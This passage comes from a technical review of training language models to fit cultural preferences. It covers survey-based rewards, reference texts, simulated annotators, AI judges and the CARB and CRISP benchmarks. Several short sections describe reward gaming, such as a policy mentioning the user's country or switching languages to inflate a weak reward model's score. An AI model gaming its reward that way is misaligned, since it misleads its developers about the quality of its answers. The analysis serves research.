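Oh and colleagues checked the OpenAssistant-based models for bias by testing them only on pairs where a country's annotators disagreed with the global model. A model trained on filtered pairs without weights got 63% of these right but only 47% of all pairs, so it had largely learned to contradict the global model. Ordinary training got 27% of the disputed pairs right, SCPO with its original settings 41%, and tuned SCPO 29%. Oh and colleagues treat a very high score on these pairs as a sign of skew and conclude that the weighting prevents it. But the check measures how far a model departs from the global model, and they caution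 that the pairs do not capture authentic cultural values. The original settings arguably made SCPO a better cultural method than the tuned version, because it learned more of the disputed preferences at nearly the same overall accuracy.

### Deciding which community a user belongs to

Even a perfect reward model for each community would serve some users badly. A fifth of community B's members prefer the frank refusal, but a policy trained on B's data alone would favour the indirect one by a million to one. If the label is a country, the policy applies the most common view there to everyone, despite the differences Re3Culture found within countries. Oh and colleagues acknowledge this risk and caution that preferences expressed in English may not carry over to Spanish or Hebrew.

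Imperfect labels can still do more good than harm. If the probabilities in the example are read as shares of people, 62% get the answer they prefer when everyone gets answer 1. The share rises to 86% when members of A get answer 1 and members of B get answer 2. Users assigned to the wrong community will probably get the answer they don't prefer, but using labels still satisfies more people overall as long as fewer than a third of users are misassigned. This threshold is lower when the communities differ less, because there is less to gain from separating them.

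The average does not show which users are most affected by mistakes. A developer who infers community from language or location will most often be wrong about migrants, religious minorities and people who write to a chatbot in English. Such inferences can also expose a user's religion or ethnicity to anyone who notices how the answers change. Asking users avoids most of these problems, and Yao and colleagues would let a user's own stated values override the community's. But many users will never open a settings page, and some would rather not be classified.

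Someone also has to decide which communities to list. Brodkey and colleagues' guarantees cover only groups named before training, so an unlisted group gets no protection of its own. A worst-group objective gives a listed group of a thousand people the same priority as one of a hundred million. Splitting Arabic speakers into 22 countries instead of treating them as one group would therefore change the advice that people in Beirut receive, even if the annotators' judgments stayed the same.

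## Replacing human annotators with surveys, norms and AI judges

Splitting Arabic speakers into 22 communities would mean recruiting annotators in all 22. At the rates in the earlier budget, the basic design would cost between $462,000 and $1.5 million. Developers have therefore looked for cheaper sources of reward, but each requires an assumption that human comparisons would not.

| Source | Where the reward comes from | What developers assume |
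|---|---|---|
| Surveys | A country's answers to a values survey, rewritten as norms | General opinions settle which advice fits |
| Reference texts | Statements about a culture, mostly from the web | The statements are accurate, and a good answer repeats them |
| Simulated annotators | A model told to respond as a member of the community | The model captures how members differ from one another |
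| AI judges | A model that scores answers, with or without a reference | The model reads an answer as members would |

Projects often combine these substitutes for human annotators. CultureRL takes its norms from a survey and CulFiT takes its facts from reference texts, and both use language models to compare answers with that material.

### How CultureRL turns a survey into a reward

In *CultureRL*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) built a reward from the World Values Survey (WVS) without asking anyone to compare two answers. They kept the survey questions whose most common answer differed between countries, and from these GPT-4o selected the 62 tied to themes such as gender roles and family obligations. The researchers reduced each question to a short concept, such as "Work prioritization over leisure", and an algorithm grouped the concepts by meaning into eight clusters.

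They then wrote each country's most common answer to each question as a norm. Iraq's norms include strong agreement that adult children have a duty to give their parents long-term care.

During training, the policy, a version of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, generates a group of answers to a prompt. The software finds the cluster closest in meaning to the prompt and looks up the target country's norms in it. If no cluster is close enough, it discards the prompt. GPT-4o-mini compares each answer with the norms. An answer scores +1 if it supports at least one norm and contradicts none, −1 if it contradicts any, and 0 if it is unrelated or evasive. GRPO then uses these scores to update the policy.

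The training prompts, 500 per country, came from CultureLLM, an earlier set of synthetic questions and answers based on the WVS. CultureRL used only the questions, while the SFT models in the comparison learned to imitate the answers. The table shows how closely each model's answers to the WVS matched that country's distribution of answers, where 100 is a perfect match.

| Country | SFT, one country | CultureRL, one country | SFT, all nine | CultureRL, all nine |
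|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 77.95 | 78.14 | 80.66 | 83.65 |
| Bangladesh | 74.84 | 81.20 | 78.07 | 81.53 |
| Brazil | 77.91 | 77.40 | 79.47 | 83.58 |
| China | 72.61 | 77.07 | 76.65 | 80.59 |
| Germany | 76.43 | 80.52 | 80.74 | 84.57 |
| Iraq | 75.04 | 86.35 | 77.75 | 83.80 |
| South Korea | 75.53 | 78.50 | 81.35 | 80.97 |
| Turkey | 75.91 | 79.98 | 79.92 | 81.59 |
| United States | 76.55 | 76.72 | 80.68 | 84.72 |
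| Average | 75.86 | 79.54 | 79.48 | 82.78 |

Among models trained for a single country, CultureRL beat SFT by 3.7 points on average, but Iraq accounted for a third of the total gain. The two methods scored almost the same in Argentina and the United States, and SFT did slightly better in Brazil. SFT on all nine countries together matched the average of CultureRL on one country at a time, so pooling the training examples helped as much as switching to reinforcement learning, and doing both helped most.

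The choice of norms strongly affected the score in Iraq. Giving the judge all of Iraq's norms instead of one cluster lowered the score from 86.35 to 82.84. Giving it the five norms closest to each prompt lowered the score to 72.34, barely above the untrained model's 70.80. The same changes lowered the score by at most about 2 points in Turkey and 1 point in the United States.

### One survey on both sides of the test

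The norms, the training prompts and the main benchmark all derive from the WVS, so a high score may mean that the policy has learned the survey's questions rather than the culture. This problem affects the comparison with SFT less, because the SFT models' training answers also came from the survey. A better test would be to train on some survey questions and evaluate on the rest. Qi and colleagues did this in their privacy study, keeping all 20 rewordings of a question together in either the training set or the test set.

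Zhao and colleagues ran three other tests. On a questionnaire for Hofstede's six cultural dimensions, the one-country CultureRL models came closer to the published national scores than SFT did in eight of nine countries. They were still far from those scores, with an average distance of 120. A model would get that distance by missing every dimension by 49 points, on scales that run roughly from 0 to 100.

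The most independent test was content moderation, which includes detecting hate speech and offensive language in nine languages. The one-country CultureRL models beat SFT in all nine, by between 0.1 points for Bangladesh and 14.5 for Brazil. This suggests that the training taught the models more than survey answers, although detecting abuse also depends on general language skill.

Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o compare open-ended answers from CultureRL and SFT to 100 PRISM questions, and CultureRL won more often in most countries. But they gave GPT-4o the target country's full list of WVS norms to judge by, so this test again rewarded agreement with the survey.

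They checked the reward on 101 answers judged against Chinese norms. GPT-4o-mini matched the human labels 81% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.71 (on the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha). This is decent accuracy for a small, cheap model, but it shows only that GPT-4o-mini can usually tell whether an answer supports a written norm. The check did not test whether Chinese readers would find the answers fitting, and it did not cover the other eight countries.

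GRPO can also magnify the remaining errors. Suppose the policy supports the norm in all eight answers to a prompt. If the judge errs independently on 19% of answers, it will misjudge at least one of the eight about four times in five. If it wrongly gives only one answer −1, that answer gets an advantage of −2.6 and the others get 0.4 each, although all eight are equally good. Random errors like this should average out over many prompts, but a judge that consistently misreads a certain kind of answer will keep pushing the policy away from such answers.

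### When the most common answer becomes the norm

Turning the most common answer into a norm discards how common it was. Suppose 55% of people in one country and 95% in another agree with a statement about duty to parents. Both countries get the same norm, and in both, an answer that agrees earns 2 points more than one that disagrees. If the two answers are equally likely under the reference policy and β is 0.1, the optimal policy agrees about 485 million times as often as it disagrees. Preference pairs from the first country would have implied a reward gap of only 0.2, and the optimal policy would have agreed about 7 times as often as it disagreed.

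The WVS benchmark compares whole distributions, so it penalises this loss, but only lightly. On a question with two possible answers, a model that always gave the majority's answer would score 73 in the divided country and 97 in the united one. Scores around 80 could therefore come from a policy that has lost most minority views. If Iraqis agreed more on these questions than people elsewhere, that could also help explain Iraq's high score.

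Other ways of combining survey answers also have faults. Qi and colleagues summarised the answers to each of 94 WVS questions by the mean, the median or the most common answer, and found that the choice greatly affected their results. If half of a country's respondents answer 1 on a four-point scale and half answer 4, the mean is 2.5, which is far from anyone's answer. Keeping the full distribution would avoid this problem, but developers would then need to reward sets of answers, because no single answer can match a 55 to 45 split.

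The scoring rule also discourages balanced advice. An answer that presents both sides may contradict a norm and earn −1, which is less than a refusal earns. In one of the paper's examples, a PRISM participant asks whether someone who has cut off their family should still pay for relatives' care or funerals. The CultureRL model for Iraq answers yes, because family is very important in Iraqi culture. The SFT model acknowledges that the user may feel conflicted and offers points to consider. Zhao and colleagues prefer the decisive answer because it reflects the dominant values more closely. But an Iraqi who asks this question may well have already departed from those values, and could find the SFT model's reply more helpful.

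The norms would not help on many everyday prompts. For the cousin's loan, the closest Iraqi norm might be that family is very important. The frank and the indirect reply both refuse the loan, so GPT-4o-mini would probably score them equally, and a group with equal scores gives GRPO no training signal. Even when a norm applies, it is only a general opinion, and Re3Culture found that general opinions are a weak guide to people's priorities in a particular situation.

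### CulFiT and facts that a model can check

In *CulFiT*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2025) started from texts instead of opinions. They took statements about cultures from three existing collections (CANDLE, CultureAtlas and CultureBank) and had a language model combine related statements into paragraphs. The same model wrote questions that each paragraph could answer, with a reference answer for each question. The model to be trained then answered the questions.

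The language model then split both answers into short factual claims, which Feng and colleagues call knowledge units. It labelled each claim in the reference answer as present in, missing from or contradicted by the trained model's answer, and summarised these labels in a critique. In the SFT stage, the trained model received the question, its first answer and the critique, and learned to produce the reference answer. This stage used 25,344 English examples and 20,140 in other languages.

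The comparison of units also provides a score:

$$P = \frac{\text{matching units}}{\text{units in the answer}}, \qquad R = \frac{\text{matching units}}{\text{units in the reference}}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose a reference answer about wedding gifts in China has five units and a model's answer has four, three of which match. Precision is 0.75, recall is 0.6 and F1 is 0.67. Feng and colleagues used answers with an F1 below 0.7 for DPO, presumably as the rejected answers, with the reference as the chosen answer. This gave them 16,334 preference pairs. They tried thresholds from 0.5 to 1.0 and got the best results at 0.7. Higher thresholds included better answers but made the trained model worse, perhaps because the two answers in those pairs were too similar to show where the error was.

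They also added three units to every answer, naming the cultural group, the topic and the group's main language. These are easy to check, but they reward identifying a culture rather than giving advice that fits it. If the answer about wedding gifts got all three right, its F1 would rise to 0.8, and it would no longer count as weak even though it missed two of the five facts.

Feng and colleagues report that the F1 of Llama3.1-8B rose from 64.5 to 72.9 on a test set they had made by the same method. It reached 70.8 without the DPO data, so most of the gain came from the earlier stage and the selected pairs added about 2 points. The model also improved on tests from other researchers, with accuracy on CulturalBench rising from 66.5% to 73.1% and scores on BLEnD rising in 15 of 16 countries or regions. These are solid gains in cultural knowledge, and they required no new human labels.

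The method works better for facts than for values. A reference text can establish that the number four sounds like the word for death in Chinese, but not whether a guest should care. A frank refusal to the cousin would lose points if the reference recommended an excuse, as with CARE's reference answers.

Splitting an answer into units also loses tone and emphasis, since two answers can contain the same claims and differ greatly in tact. One sample question is about the social tensions behind the different rules on the hijab in Gaza, Iran, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. The reference answer is mostly laws, dates and penalties, which are much easier to check than an account of the tensions.

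Feng and colleagues also report that the trained models' answers to Hofstede's questionnaire moved closer to the national scores, which they interpret as better alignment with values. For Llama, the distance fell from 175 to 135, but the model was still off by an average of about 55 points per dimension.

### Simulated annotators

A developer can also ask a model to respond as a member of the community would. Yao and colleagues tested this by comparing models with the participants of Re3Culture. They used recent general models such as GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, regional models from Japan, South Korea and Singapore, and 22 versions of Qwen3.5-27B that they had fine-tuned for particular countries on existing cultural data. Some prompts named only the culture, while others described an actual participant's demographic profile.

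Role-play brought the models' answers to Schwartz's values questionnaire closer to the communities' answers. But a random subset of the real participants, sometimes only a fifth of them, still matched the full sample much better than the models did. Role-play did not consistently improve the match on open-ended questions about particular situations.

The simulated people were also too alike. A model's answers varied less between demographic profiles than real people's answers vary between demographic groups. The model's answers were also closer to those of adults aged 18 to 44 than to those of older people. In Singapore, they matched Chinese, Indian and Malay participants better than smaller groups such as Eurasians.

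Some of these gaps may come from the test itself. Yao and colleagues ran each demographic profile once at a low temperature, which limits random variation of the kind found in people's answers. The averages of small groups are also noisier, so any model would tend to look further from them. These effects could exaggerate the lack of variety in the models' answers and the poor match for Eurasians, but they don't obviously explain why the models sounded more like the community's official view.

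The lack of variety is a serious problem for reward data. A hundred simulated annotators may seem to show a strong consensus when they are only repeating one model's idea of a typical member of the group. The older relatives who would object to a frank refusal are also among the people the simulations represent least well.

### How well AI judges agree with native speakers

AI judges do best when they are given a standard to apply. For *The Culture Within* (2026), three annotators and two AI judges decided whether answers followed a documented norm, which is close to GPT-4o-mini's task in CultureRL. Each judge agreed with about 86% of the annotators' labels (kappa 0.72 and 0.73). In most disagreements, the judge rejected an answer that the annotator accepted. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), where judges marked answers to traditional riddles as right or wrong, kappa between judges and people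 was about 0.8, nearly as high as between two people.

AI judges do much worse when they have to find errors themselves. For *JuICE* (2026), 44 native speakers marked errors in 1,050 stories, lists of ideas and pieces of advice written for the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 55% of the confirmed errors, and only 46% of the passages it flagged were confirmed errors. No judge found more than 48% of the errors that people had spotted.

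The judges mainly missed errors of association and omission. For example, one Indonesian story presented jasmine as a pleasant city smell, although Indonesian readers associate it with funerals and ceremonies. Matching exact passages is a strict test, so these numbers overstate how often a judge would choose the worse of two answers. They still show that a judge can accept an answer that native speakers would find odd.

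*CURE* (2025) is more favourable to AI judges, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.81 between an AI judge and three trained annotators. Of the 78 cases of strong disagreement, 38% involved distinctions between subgroups and 32% involved conflicts between norms where the judge had missed an implicit priority. Questions of value often involve such distinctions and conflicts.

Agreement also varies widely by language and community. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), representatives of five African communities and five AI judges rated the same AI-generated stories. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) compares Gemini 2.0 Flash with one human annotator on 1,238 answers. The table adds the range from *CulturalRiddles*. Kappa and correlation are different measures, so the rows are comparable only within each task.

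| Task | Language or community | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Marking riddle answers | Belarusian and Catalan | Kappa 0.98 |
| Marking riddle answers | Swahili | Kappa 0.65 |
| Rating stories | Luo | Correlation 0.82–0.89 |
| Rating stories | Hausa | Correlation 0.67–0.80 |
| Rating stories | Kikuyu | Correlation 0.50–0.64 |
| Rating stories | AmaXhosa | Correlation 0.26–0.40 |
| Scoring answers on four criteria | Igbo | Kappa 0.10–0.83, depending on the criterion |

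Disagreement among people explains some of this variation. In *CuBEs*, Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji (2026) asked 60 people in 12 countries whether a chatbot's behaviour in short English scenes was biased, sycophantic or otherwise harmful. The best AI judge reached a weighted kappa of 0.63 with the majority view, and judges did best in the countries where annotators agreed most with one another. But disagreement among people can't explain the gap between the Luo and AmaXhosa stories, because the representatives within each group agreed with one another to about the same degree.

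AI judges also err in both directions. They scored stories for the Xichangana community 35 to 45 points higher than its representatives did. In *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), which covers language lessons in ten African languages, GPT-5.2 was usually stricter than native speakers, with larger gaps in languages such as Yoruba and Zulu. A uniform error would do no harm in GRPO, which subtracts the group's average score. A low correlation with human scores is worse, because the judge then ranks the answers wrongly.

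Earlier general-purpose studies found even weaker agreement. The review *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) cites one in which GPT-4's average kappa with people was 0.49 when it compared two answers and 0.31 when it rated answers one at a time. Results were notably poor in Bengali and Odia. Newer judges are better, but high average agreement in one language is no reason to trust them in another.

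Even high agreement with human annotators does not establish whose views an AI judge reproduces. *Jury Duty* (2026), a study of how models judge American and Chinese images, makes this objection and warns that a judge's cultural leaning can pass into the next model through training. A judge that agreed perfectly with CARE's international students would reproduce only those students' opinions.

### What developers can delegate

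Models can take over much of the work that has a written standard. They can check an answer against known facts, discard prompts that have nothing to do with culture, and decide whether an answer supports a norm that members of the community have written. People should still check samples of their output for each task. *No Shortcuts to Culture* (2026) found that an AI judge recognised acceptable questions about Indonesian culture fairly well but was less reliable at spotting unacceptable ones, which are mainly what a filter needs to catch.

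Using two AI judges can also help developers decide which cases need human review. In *CulturalRiddles*, human annotators disagreed more often about answers that the AI judges also disagreed about. Developers could accept the cases on which two judges agree and send the rest to people. They would also need to send some of the agreed cases, because both judges can misunderstand the same thing, such as the meaning of jasmine.

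Members of the community still have to say which norms matter and how divided they are over them, and to judge advice whose quality depends on tact or values. A survey can provide a first draft of the norms if developers keep the share of people who gave each answer, but developers still need to ask people which refusal they would send to the cousin.

Checking an AI judge against human annotators costs far less than replacing it with them. If three people in each community each compared 300 pairs of answers, at five minutes per pair, the work would take 75 hours per community. At the earlier rates, that would cost between $2,100 and $6,750, a tenth of the cost of the basic design. If the judge agreed with the annotators on 80% of pairs, the margin of error would be about 4.5 percentage points. The sample should include answers from late in training, because a policy can learn to exploit its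 judge. CultureRL's check used answers from the model before training, when it could not yet have learned to do this.

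## Testing whether a reward model recognises culture

Training a policy is expensive, so developers first test whether their reward model, or the AI judge standing in for one, can tell a fitting answer from an unfitting one. The usual test presents several answers to each prompt, one of them labelled as right, and measures how often the reward model scores that answer highest. A good result matters only if it predicts the quality of policies. Researchers check this by grading the answers that the reward model picks from several written by a policy (best-of-N selection), or by training a policy against each of many reward models and comparing the policies.

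### What translated benchmarks miss

*M-RewardBench* (2024) tests reward models in 23 languages with about 2,870 items translated from RewardBench, an English collection on chat, safety and reasoning. It found that the models performed significantly worse in other languages than in English, and that they did better when the translations were better and the language had more resources. *mR3* (2025) also describes reward models as weaker outside English.

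This is useful evidence about language, but a maths problem has the same answer in Thai as in English, and a translated chat prompt keeps the topic and label of the original. A reward model could get full marks without knowing anything about Thailand. Newer tests often have the same limit. *Lost in Translation* (2026), which covers judges of images and text in 25 languages, also translates existing items, using Gemini 3 Pro.

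Research on moving reward models between languages has a similar gap. *Reuse Your Rewards* (2024) used a reward model trained in one language to align a policy in another, and found consistent benefits in summarisation and open-ended dialogue. In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment* (2024), reward models trained on English preferences scored higher on average than those trained in the target language. These results are encouraging for developers without annotators in the target language, since skills such as noticing that an answer ignores the question seem to carry over.

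Accuracy on translated preferences doesn't show that a reward model recognises cultural differences. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) trained reward models on English preferences from three Reddit forums, including one for legal advice, and tested them on Korean, Thai and Chinese translations, where they were 57% to 68% accurate. The correct answer in the Korean test is still the one that English-speaking Reddit users preferred, so even perfect accuracy would not show that a model can predict what Koreans prefer.

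### How CARB works

Zhang and colleagues built CARB to test cultural content directly. It has 8,576 items for ten cultures, which they label by language. The Arabic items cover Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Jordan, the Spanish items cover Spain and Mexico, and the English items cover the United States and Britain.

| Domain | Items | Source of the prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense knowledge | 2,080 | Statements about cultures, which GPT-4o turned into questions |
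| Values | 2,496 | World Values Survey questions |
| Linguistics | 2,000 | Idioms from language-learning websites and existing datasets |
| Safety | 2,000 | Existing datasets of toxic text |

Each item has one right answer and three wrong ones. Strong models generated the right answers from the prompt and a matching reference text, and software made them retry if an answer strayed too far from the reference. Models generated the wrong answers from a reference about another culture, such as American customs for a question about China. One item asks which statements about Chinese etiquette are true. The right answer describes tipping as demeaning because it is something a superior does to an inferior, and two of the wrong answers describe it as a normal sign of appreciation.

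Guessing would score 25%. The best model, Qwen3-235B, averaged 76.5%, and GPT-4.1 averaged 75.9%. Seven of the top ten models, including these two, are AI judges. The best conventional reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, reached 73.0%. The comparison favours the judges somewhat, because they were prompted to look for cultural awareness and given all four answers together. A conventional reward model scores each answer alone and without instructions.

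Reward models score much lower on CARB than on M-RewardBench, but the gap may not show a cultural deficit. On the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese items, the Skywork model scored 90.1% on M-RewardBench and 72.6% on CARB. CARB is harder partly because each item has three wrong answers instead of one. A reward model with an independent 90% chance of beating each wrong answer would beat all three 73% of the time, so the format alone could explain the drop.

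### What counts as a right answer

Values were the hardest domain and safety the easiest, with most safety scores near 80%. The test items help explain both results. In one values item, the prompt asks the model to play a Japanese person and rate, from 1 to 10, whether science and technology make life healthier, easier and more comfortable. The item's survey value, from 1,353 Japanese respondents, is 8. The right answer gives roughly that rating. Two of the wrong answers give a 1, and the third gives no number but says that modern life has lost something important. A wrong answer would better represent a Japanese person who distrusts technology. The item tests whether a reward model can recognise a typical survey reply, which is quite different from knowing what advice to give about a cousin's loan.

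The safety domain has the opposite problem, because parts of it have little to do with culture. In one Spanish-language item, a user swears about the arrest of a hacker. The right answer objects to the swearing, a wrong answer calls for more hacking, and the item's record names no country. A reward model with ordinary safety training could choose the right answer without knowing anything about Spain or Mexico.

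Some labels also look arbitrary. One example asks for the politest way to decline a colleague's invitation. The answer labelled correct ends with "I'd love to join another time", while one labelled wrong says "maybe I can join next time". AI judges scored such answers almost equally. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a failure to make fine distinctions, but many English speakers would also find these two about equally polite.

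Three annotators checked 200 items per culture. Agreement was 81% on whether the wrong answers contained errors but only 72% on whether the right answers were culturally appropriate. The main text nevertheless describes agreement as above 80%. The annotators were students who worked from the source texts and from translations back into languages they knew, so their check was partly another comparison with the reference.

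CARB mostly measures whether a reward model can match an answer to a reference about the right culture. This is worth testing because a reward model that confuses Chinese and American etiquette is no use for either. But CARB has no items on which members of a community chose differently. PRISM comes closer to this because it collects ratings from individual participants. In one example from Oh and colleagues, a Mexican participant asked whether Israel could use nuclear bombs in Gaza, then rated a factual reply 79 and a refusal 60. Even reward models trained on a country's own PRISM ratings ordered only about 62% of that country's test pairs correctly, though some of the errors must come from noise in individual ratings.

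### Whether the scores predict better policies

For the best-of-N check, Zhang and colleagues had four policies write 16 answers to each prompt in three cultural benchmarks, and 20 reward models each chose one answer per prompt. The researchers compared each reward model's rank on CARB with the rank of its chosen answers. The rank correlations, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation, ranged from 0.34 to 0.83 and averaged 0.66. When they used ranks on M-RewardBench instead, the average was only 0.27.

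The second figure is doubtful. A reward model's rank on a downstream test can't depend on which benchmark it is compared with, yet the downstream rankings published for CARB and M-RewardBench differ. For the same policy and test, one Skywork model ranks second in one table and twelfth in the other. If the ranks in CARB's table are correct, M-RewardBench's average correlation is about 0.49.

In the other check, Zhang and colleagues used GRPO to train one 8-billion-parameter policy against each of 17 reward models, with 15,000 Arabic, Chinese and Spanish prompts. GPT-4o then graded the results on two of the benchmarks, BLEnD and OMGEval. CARB scores explained more than 60% of the variation in the grades (r² above 0.6), while M-RewardBench scores explained less than 10%.

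One odd entry causes much of that difference. It gives a reward model 31% on M-RewardBench, where guessing would give about 50%. The model's name also appears twice in the table, with different scores. Without that entry, M-RewardBench explains about 35% of the variation on BLEnD and 23% on OMGEval, while CARB still explains about two thirds on both.

CARB therefore looks like the better guide, but by a smaller margin than the paper reports. It probably has an advantage because the downstream tests also focus on cultural knowledge and reveal little about contested values. The table of GRPO results has no score for the policy before training, so it ranks the reward models but doesn't show which of them improved the policy.

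### Cultural content against surface features

A reward model can pick the right answer for the wrong reason. To find out what affects the scores, Zhang and colleagues took 100 commonsense items each in Arabic, Chinese and Spanish and edited the right answers in four ways. One of the original answers, for example, describes the Chinese as valuing collectivism and close family ties.

| Edit | The edited answer |
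|---|---|
| Change the cultural content | The Chinese value individualism and personal space |
| Remove the country label | "People" value collectivism and close family ties |
| Switch language | The original answer in Spanish, to a prompt in Chinese |
| Rephrase | The original claims in other words |

A sound reward model should react most to the change in content. Three of the ten models tested did so. They were the model with the best CARB score among the five conventional reward models and the two with the best scores among the five AI judges. The weaker models reacted more to the surface changes.

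Some of these reactions are reasonable. The question was which beliefs about the Chinese are true, so an answer about "people" is less clear, and someone who writes in Chinese usually wants a reply in Chinese. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that both edits can reasonably lower a score. Rephrasing, which gives the least reason to change a score, had the smallest effect. For the AI judges, the researchers also measured the probability each judge assigned to the answer's text instead of asking for a verdict. The two measures are correlated (0.69 for commonsense items) but not the same.

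A stricter test would compare a culturally wrong answer that names the country with a correct answer that doesn't. If the reward model scored the wrong answer higher, the country's name would have affected the score more than the content did.

### How a policy could exploit the scores

Suppose the target community prefers indirect refusals, but a weak reward model scores them only 0.2 higher than frank ones and adds 1.5 to the score of any answer that names the user's country. With β = 0.1, the optimal-policy formula gives the following result for the loan prompt.

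| Answer | Score | Share before training | Share in the optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0 | 80% | Almost 0 |
| Frank, names the country | 1.5 | 15% | 95.3% |
| Indirect | 0.2 | 4.9% | Almost 0 |
| Indirect, names the country | 1.7 | 0.1% | 4.7% |

The average score rises from 0.24 to 1.51, but nearly every answer gives the same frank advice as before, after mentioning the country and perhaps remarking on how much families matter there. Indirect refusals fall slightly, from 5% of answers.

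Reward models could also use language as a shortcut. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) gave eight reward models and AI judges the same content in 23 languages. Languages with less training data, such as Hindi and Hebrew, tended to receive higher scores than English, French or Italian. Tests that only check whether a model scores the better of two answers higher cannot detect this. One Skywork model ranked 93% of English safety pairs and 87% of Ukrainian ones correctly, but when the same cut-off score was applied to both languages, 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones were accepted.

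Zhou and colleagues warn that a policy might learn to raise its reward by switching languages. Their experiment does not test this, because they translated the prompt and the answer together. In GRPO, a bonus for Hindi cancels out if all the answers to a prompt are in Hindi. Zhang and colleagues held the prompt fixed and found that answers in a different language from the prompt usually scored lower. Two of their reward models favoured English, so a policy trained on those might drift towards English instead. Developers can guard against either shift by checking the language of each answer separately from its score.

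Zhang and colleagues also describe a GRPO run, with Qwen2.5-7B judging answers as the reward model, that they interpret as exploitation of a flawed reward. Training reward peaked around step 100 and then fell, as did the score on held-out prompts, while the policy's answers became more random. But a policy that exploits its reward model should keep earning high rewards as the quality of its answers drops. Unstable training explains a fall in both at least as well.

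### Writing criteria before judging

To address spurious features, Zhang and colleagues propose Think-as-Locals, which trains an AI judge to write down its criteria before it compares two answers. The judge lists what matters for the question, gives each criterion a weight, explains the weights, assesses both answers and then names a winner. The explicit criteria are meant to keep it from reacting to a country's name or a fluent opening.

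Training uses GRPO, with the judge as the policy and a reward in two parts. The judge earns +1 if its verdict matches the label and −1 if it doesn't. The other part measures how much the written reasoning helps the judge reach the labelled verdict:

$$R_{\text{appr}} = \frac{1}{|j|}\Big[\log P(j \mid q, y_1, y_2, z) - \log P(j \mid q, y_1, y_2)\Big]$$

where *q* is the prompt, *y₁* and *y₂* are the answers, *z* is the reasoning, *j* is the labelled verdict and |*j*| is its length in tokens. If a one-token verdict has a probability of 0.5 without the reasoning and 0.8 with it, this part is log(0.8/0.5), or 0.47. Nobody from the culture checks the criteria. If a label is wrong, criteria that justify the wrong verdict earn the reward.

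Accuracy on CARB's Arabic, Chinese and Japanese items rose for every model that Zhang and colleagues trained.

| Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.6% | 78.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 63.6% | 82.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.4% | 84.3% |
| Gemma2-9B | 58.0% | 66.7% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 42.7% | 49.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.1% | 46.6% |

These are large gains, and the trained 7-billion-parameter judge beat the untrained Qwen3-235B, which scored 76.0% on the same items. But most of the improvement may come from the training data. Of the 34,652 training examples, 15,459 were left over from building CARB, so the judge was trained partly on material made in the same way as the test. When Zhang and colleagues retrained RM-R1, another judge that reasons before giving a verdict, on comparable data, its accuracy rose from 54.6% to 75.5%. That leaves about 3 points that the new method could account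 for. The 7-billion-parameter judge gained 3.3 points on M-RewardBench.

Another 11,865 examples came from CARE. Zhang and colleagues paired answers rated 8 or higher with answers rated at most 2.5 points below the lowest-rated of these. The paired answers were therefore closer in rating than those used by Guo and colleagues, who paired the best answers with the worst.

The judge also did better on the perturbation test when it used the written criteria. Surface edits had much less effect on it, and cultural content became the main influence. But the criteria can be quite generic. In one case, the question was whether guests in China usually arrive on time or slightly late. The judge weighted accuracy at 60%, relevance at 30% and completeness at 10%, then simply stated that punctuality is the norm. Its verdict matched the label, unlike the untrained judge's, but nothing in those criteria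 is specific to China. Zhang and colleagues also do not report training a policy with Think-as-Locals as the reward, so its value for training is untested.

### Situations that leave the norm unstated

CARB's questions often ask about a custom outright, whereas a user with a problem may not mention the custom. *CRISP* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) therefore builds its tests around situations. It took 1,636 norms from existing datasets and had language models write scenes in which a character must decide what to do. A model that did not know the intended norm had to be able to infer it from the scene, and the software revised or discarded scenes that gave the norm away. This produced 4,192 questions covering 19 cultures, and 222 of the questions form a test called NormCompass. GPT-5.6 Sol is given the norm and grades the answers from 1 to 5. Its agreement with human graders (alpha of 0.73)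 was about the same as their agreement with one another (0.70).

Yuan and colleagues also trained their own reward models, called CRISP, and compared them with seven general ones on best-of-N selection. On NormCompass, a randomly chosen answer averaged 3.60. When the models chose from 16 answers, the general models' picks averaged 3.60 to 3.83 and the larger CRISP model's averaged 3.92. The comparison favours CRISP, because its training scenes came from the same process as the NormCompass scenes and the same automatic grader labelled them.

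CultureForest is a more independent test, based on open-ended answers to social situations. Picking answers at random scored 56.9, and all seven general reward models scored lower. They also did worse when choosing from 16 answers than from 8, which suggests that they were selecting for something that lowers an answer's score on this test. The seven included Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model, whose two versions are the best conventional reward models on CARB. The larger CRISP model improved from 59.5 to 60.2 with more answers to choose from.

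The general models' faults did more damage when Yuan and colleagues used one of them, a 4-billion-parameter Skywork model, to train policies with GRPO. Qwen3-4B's score on NormCompass rose from 3.27 to 3.52, but its score on CultureForest fell from 56.2 to 24.0. With CRISP as the reward, Qwen3-4B scored 3.69 on NormCompass and 57.6 on CultureForest. Qwen3-8B also lost about half its CultureForest score with the Skywork reward, and gained almost nothing there with CRISP. Drops this large may partly reflect a change in the form of the answers, such as their length, as well as worse judgment about what to do. Developers would have missed Qwen3-4B's drop if they had tested it only on NormCompass.

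## Choosing between DPO, PPO and GRPO, and why the evidence is thin

In the CRISP experiments, the optimiser stayed the same, and the choice of reward model determined whether the policy improved slightly or was ruined. Far fewer researchers have varied the optimiser instead. In the table below, only *ACE-Align* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests DPO, PPO and GRPO on the same cultural task.

| Study | Methods | Source of the preferences or reward | Cultures | Policy size (parameters) | Main test |
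|---|---|---|---|---|---|
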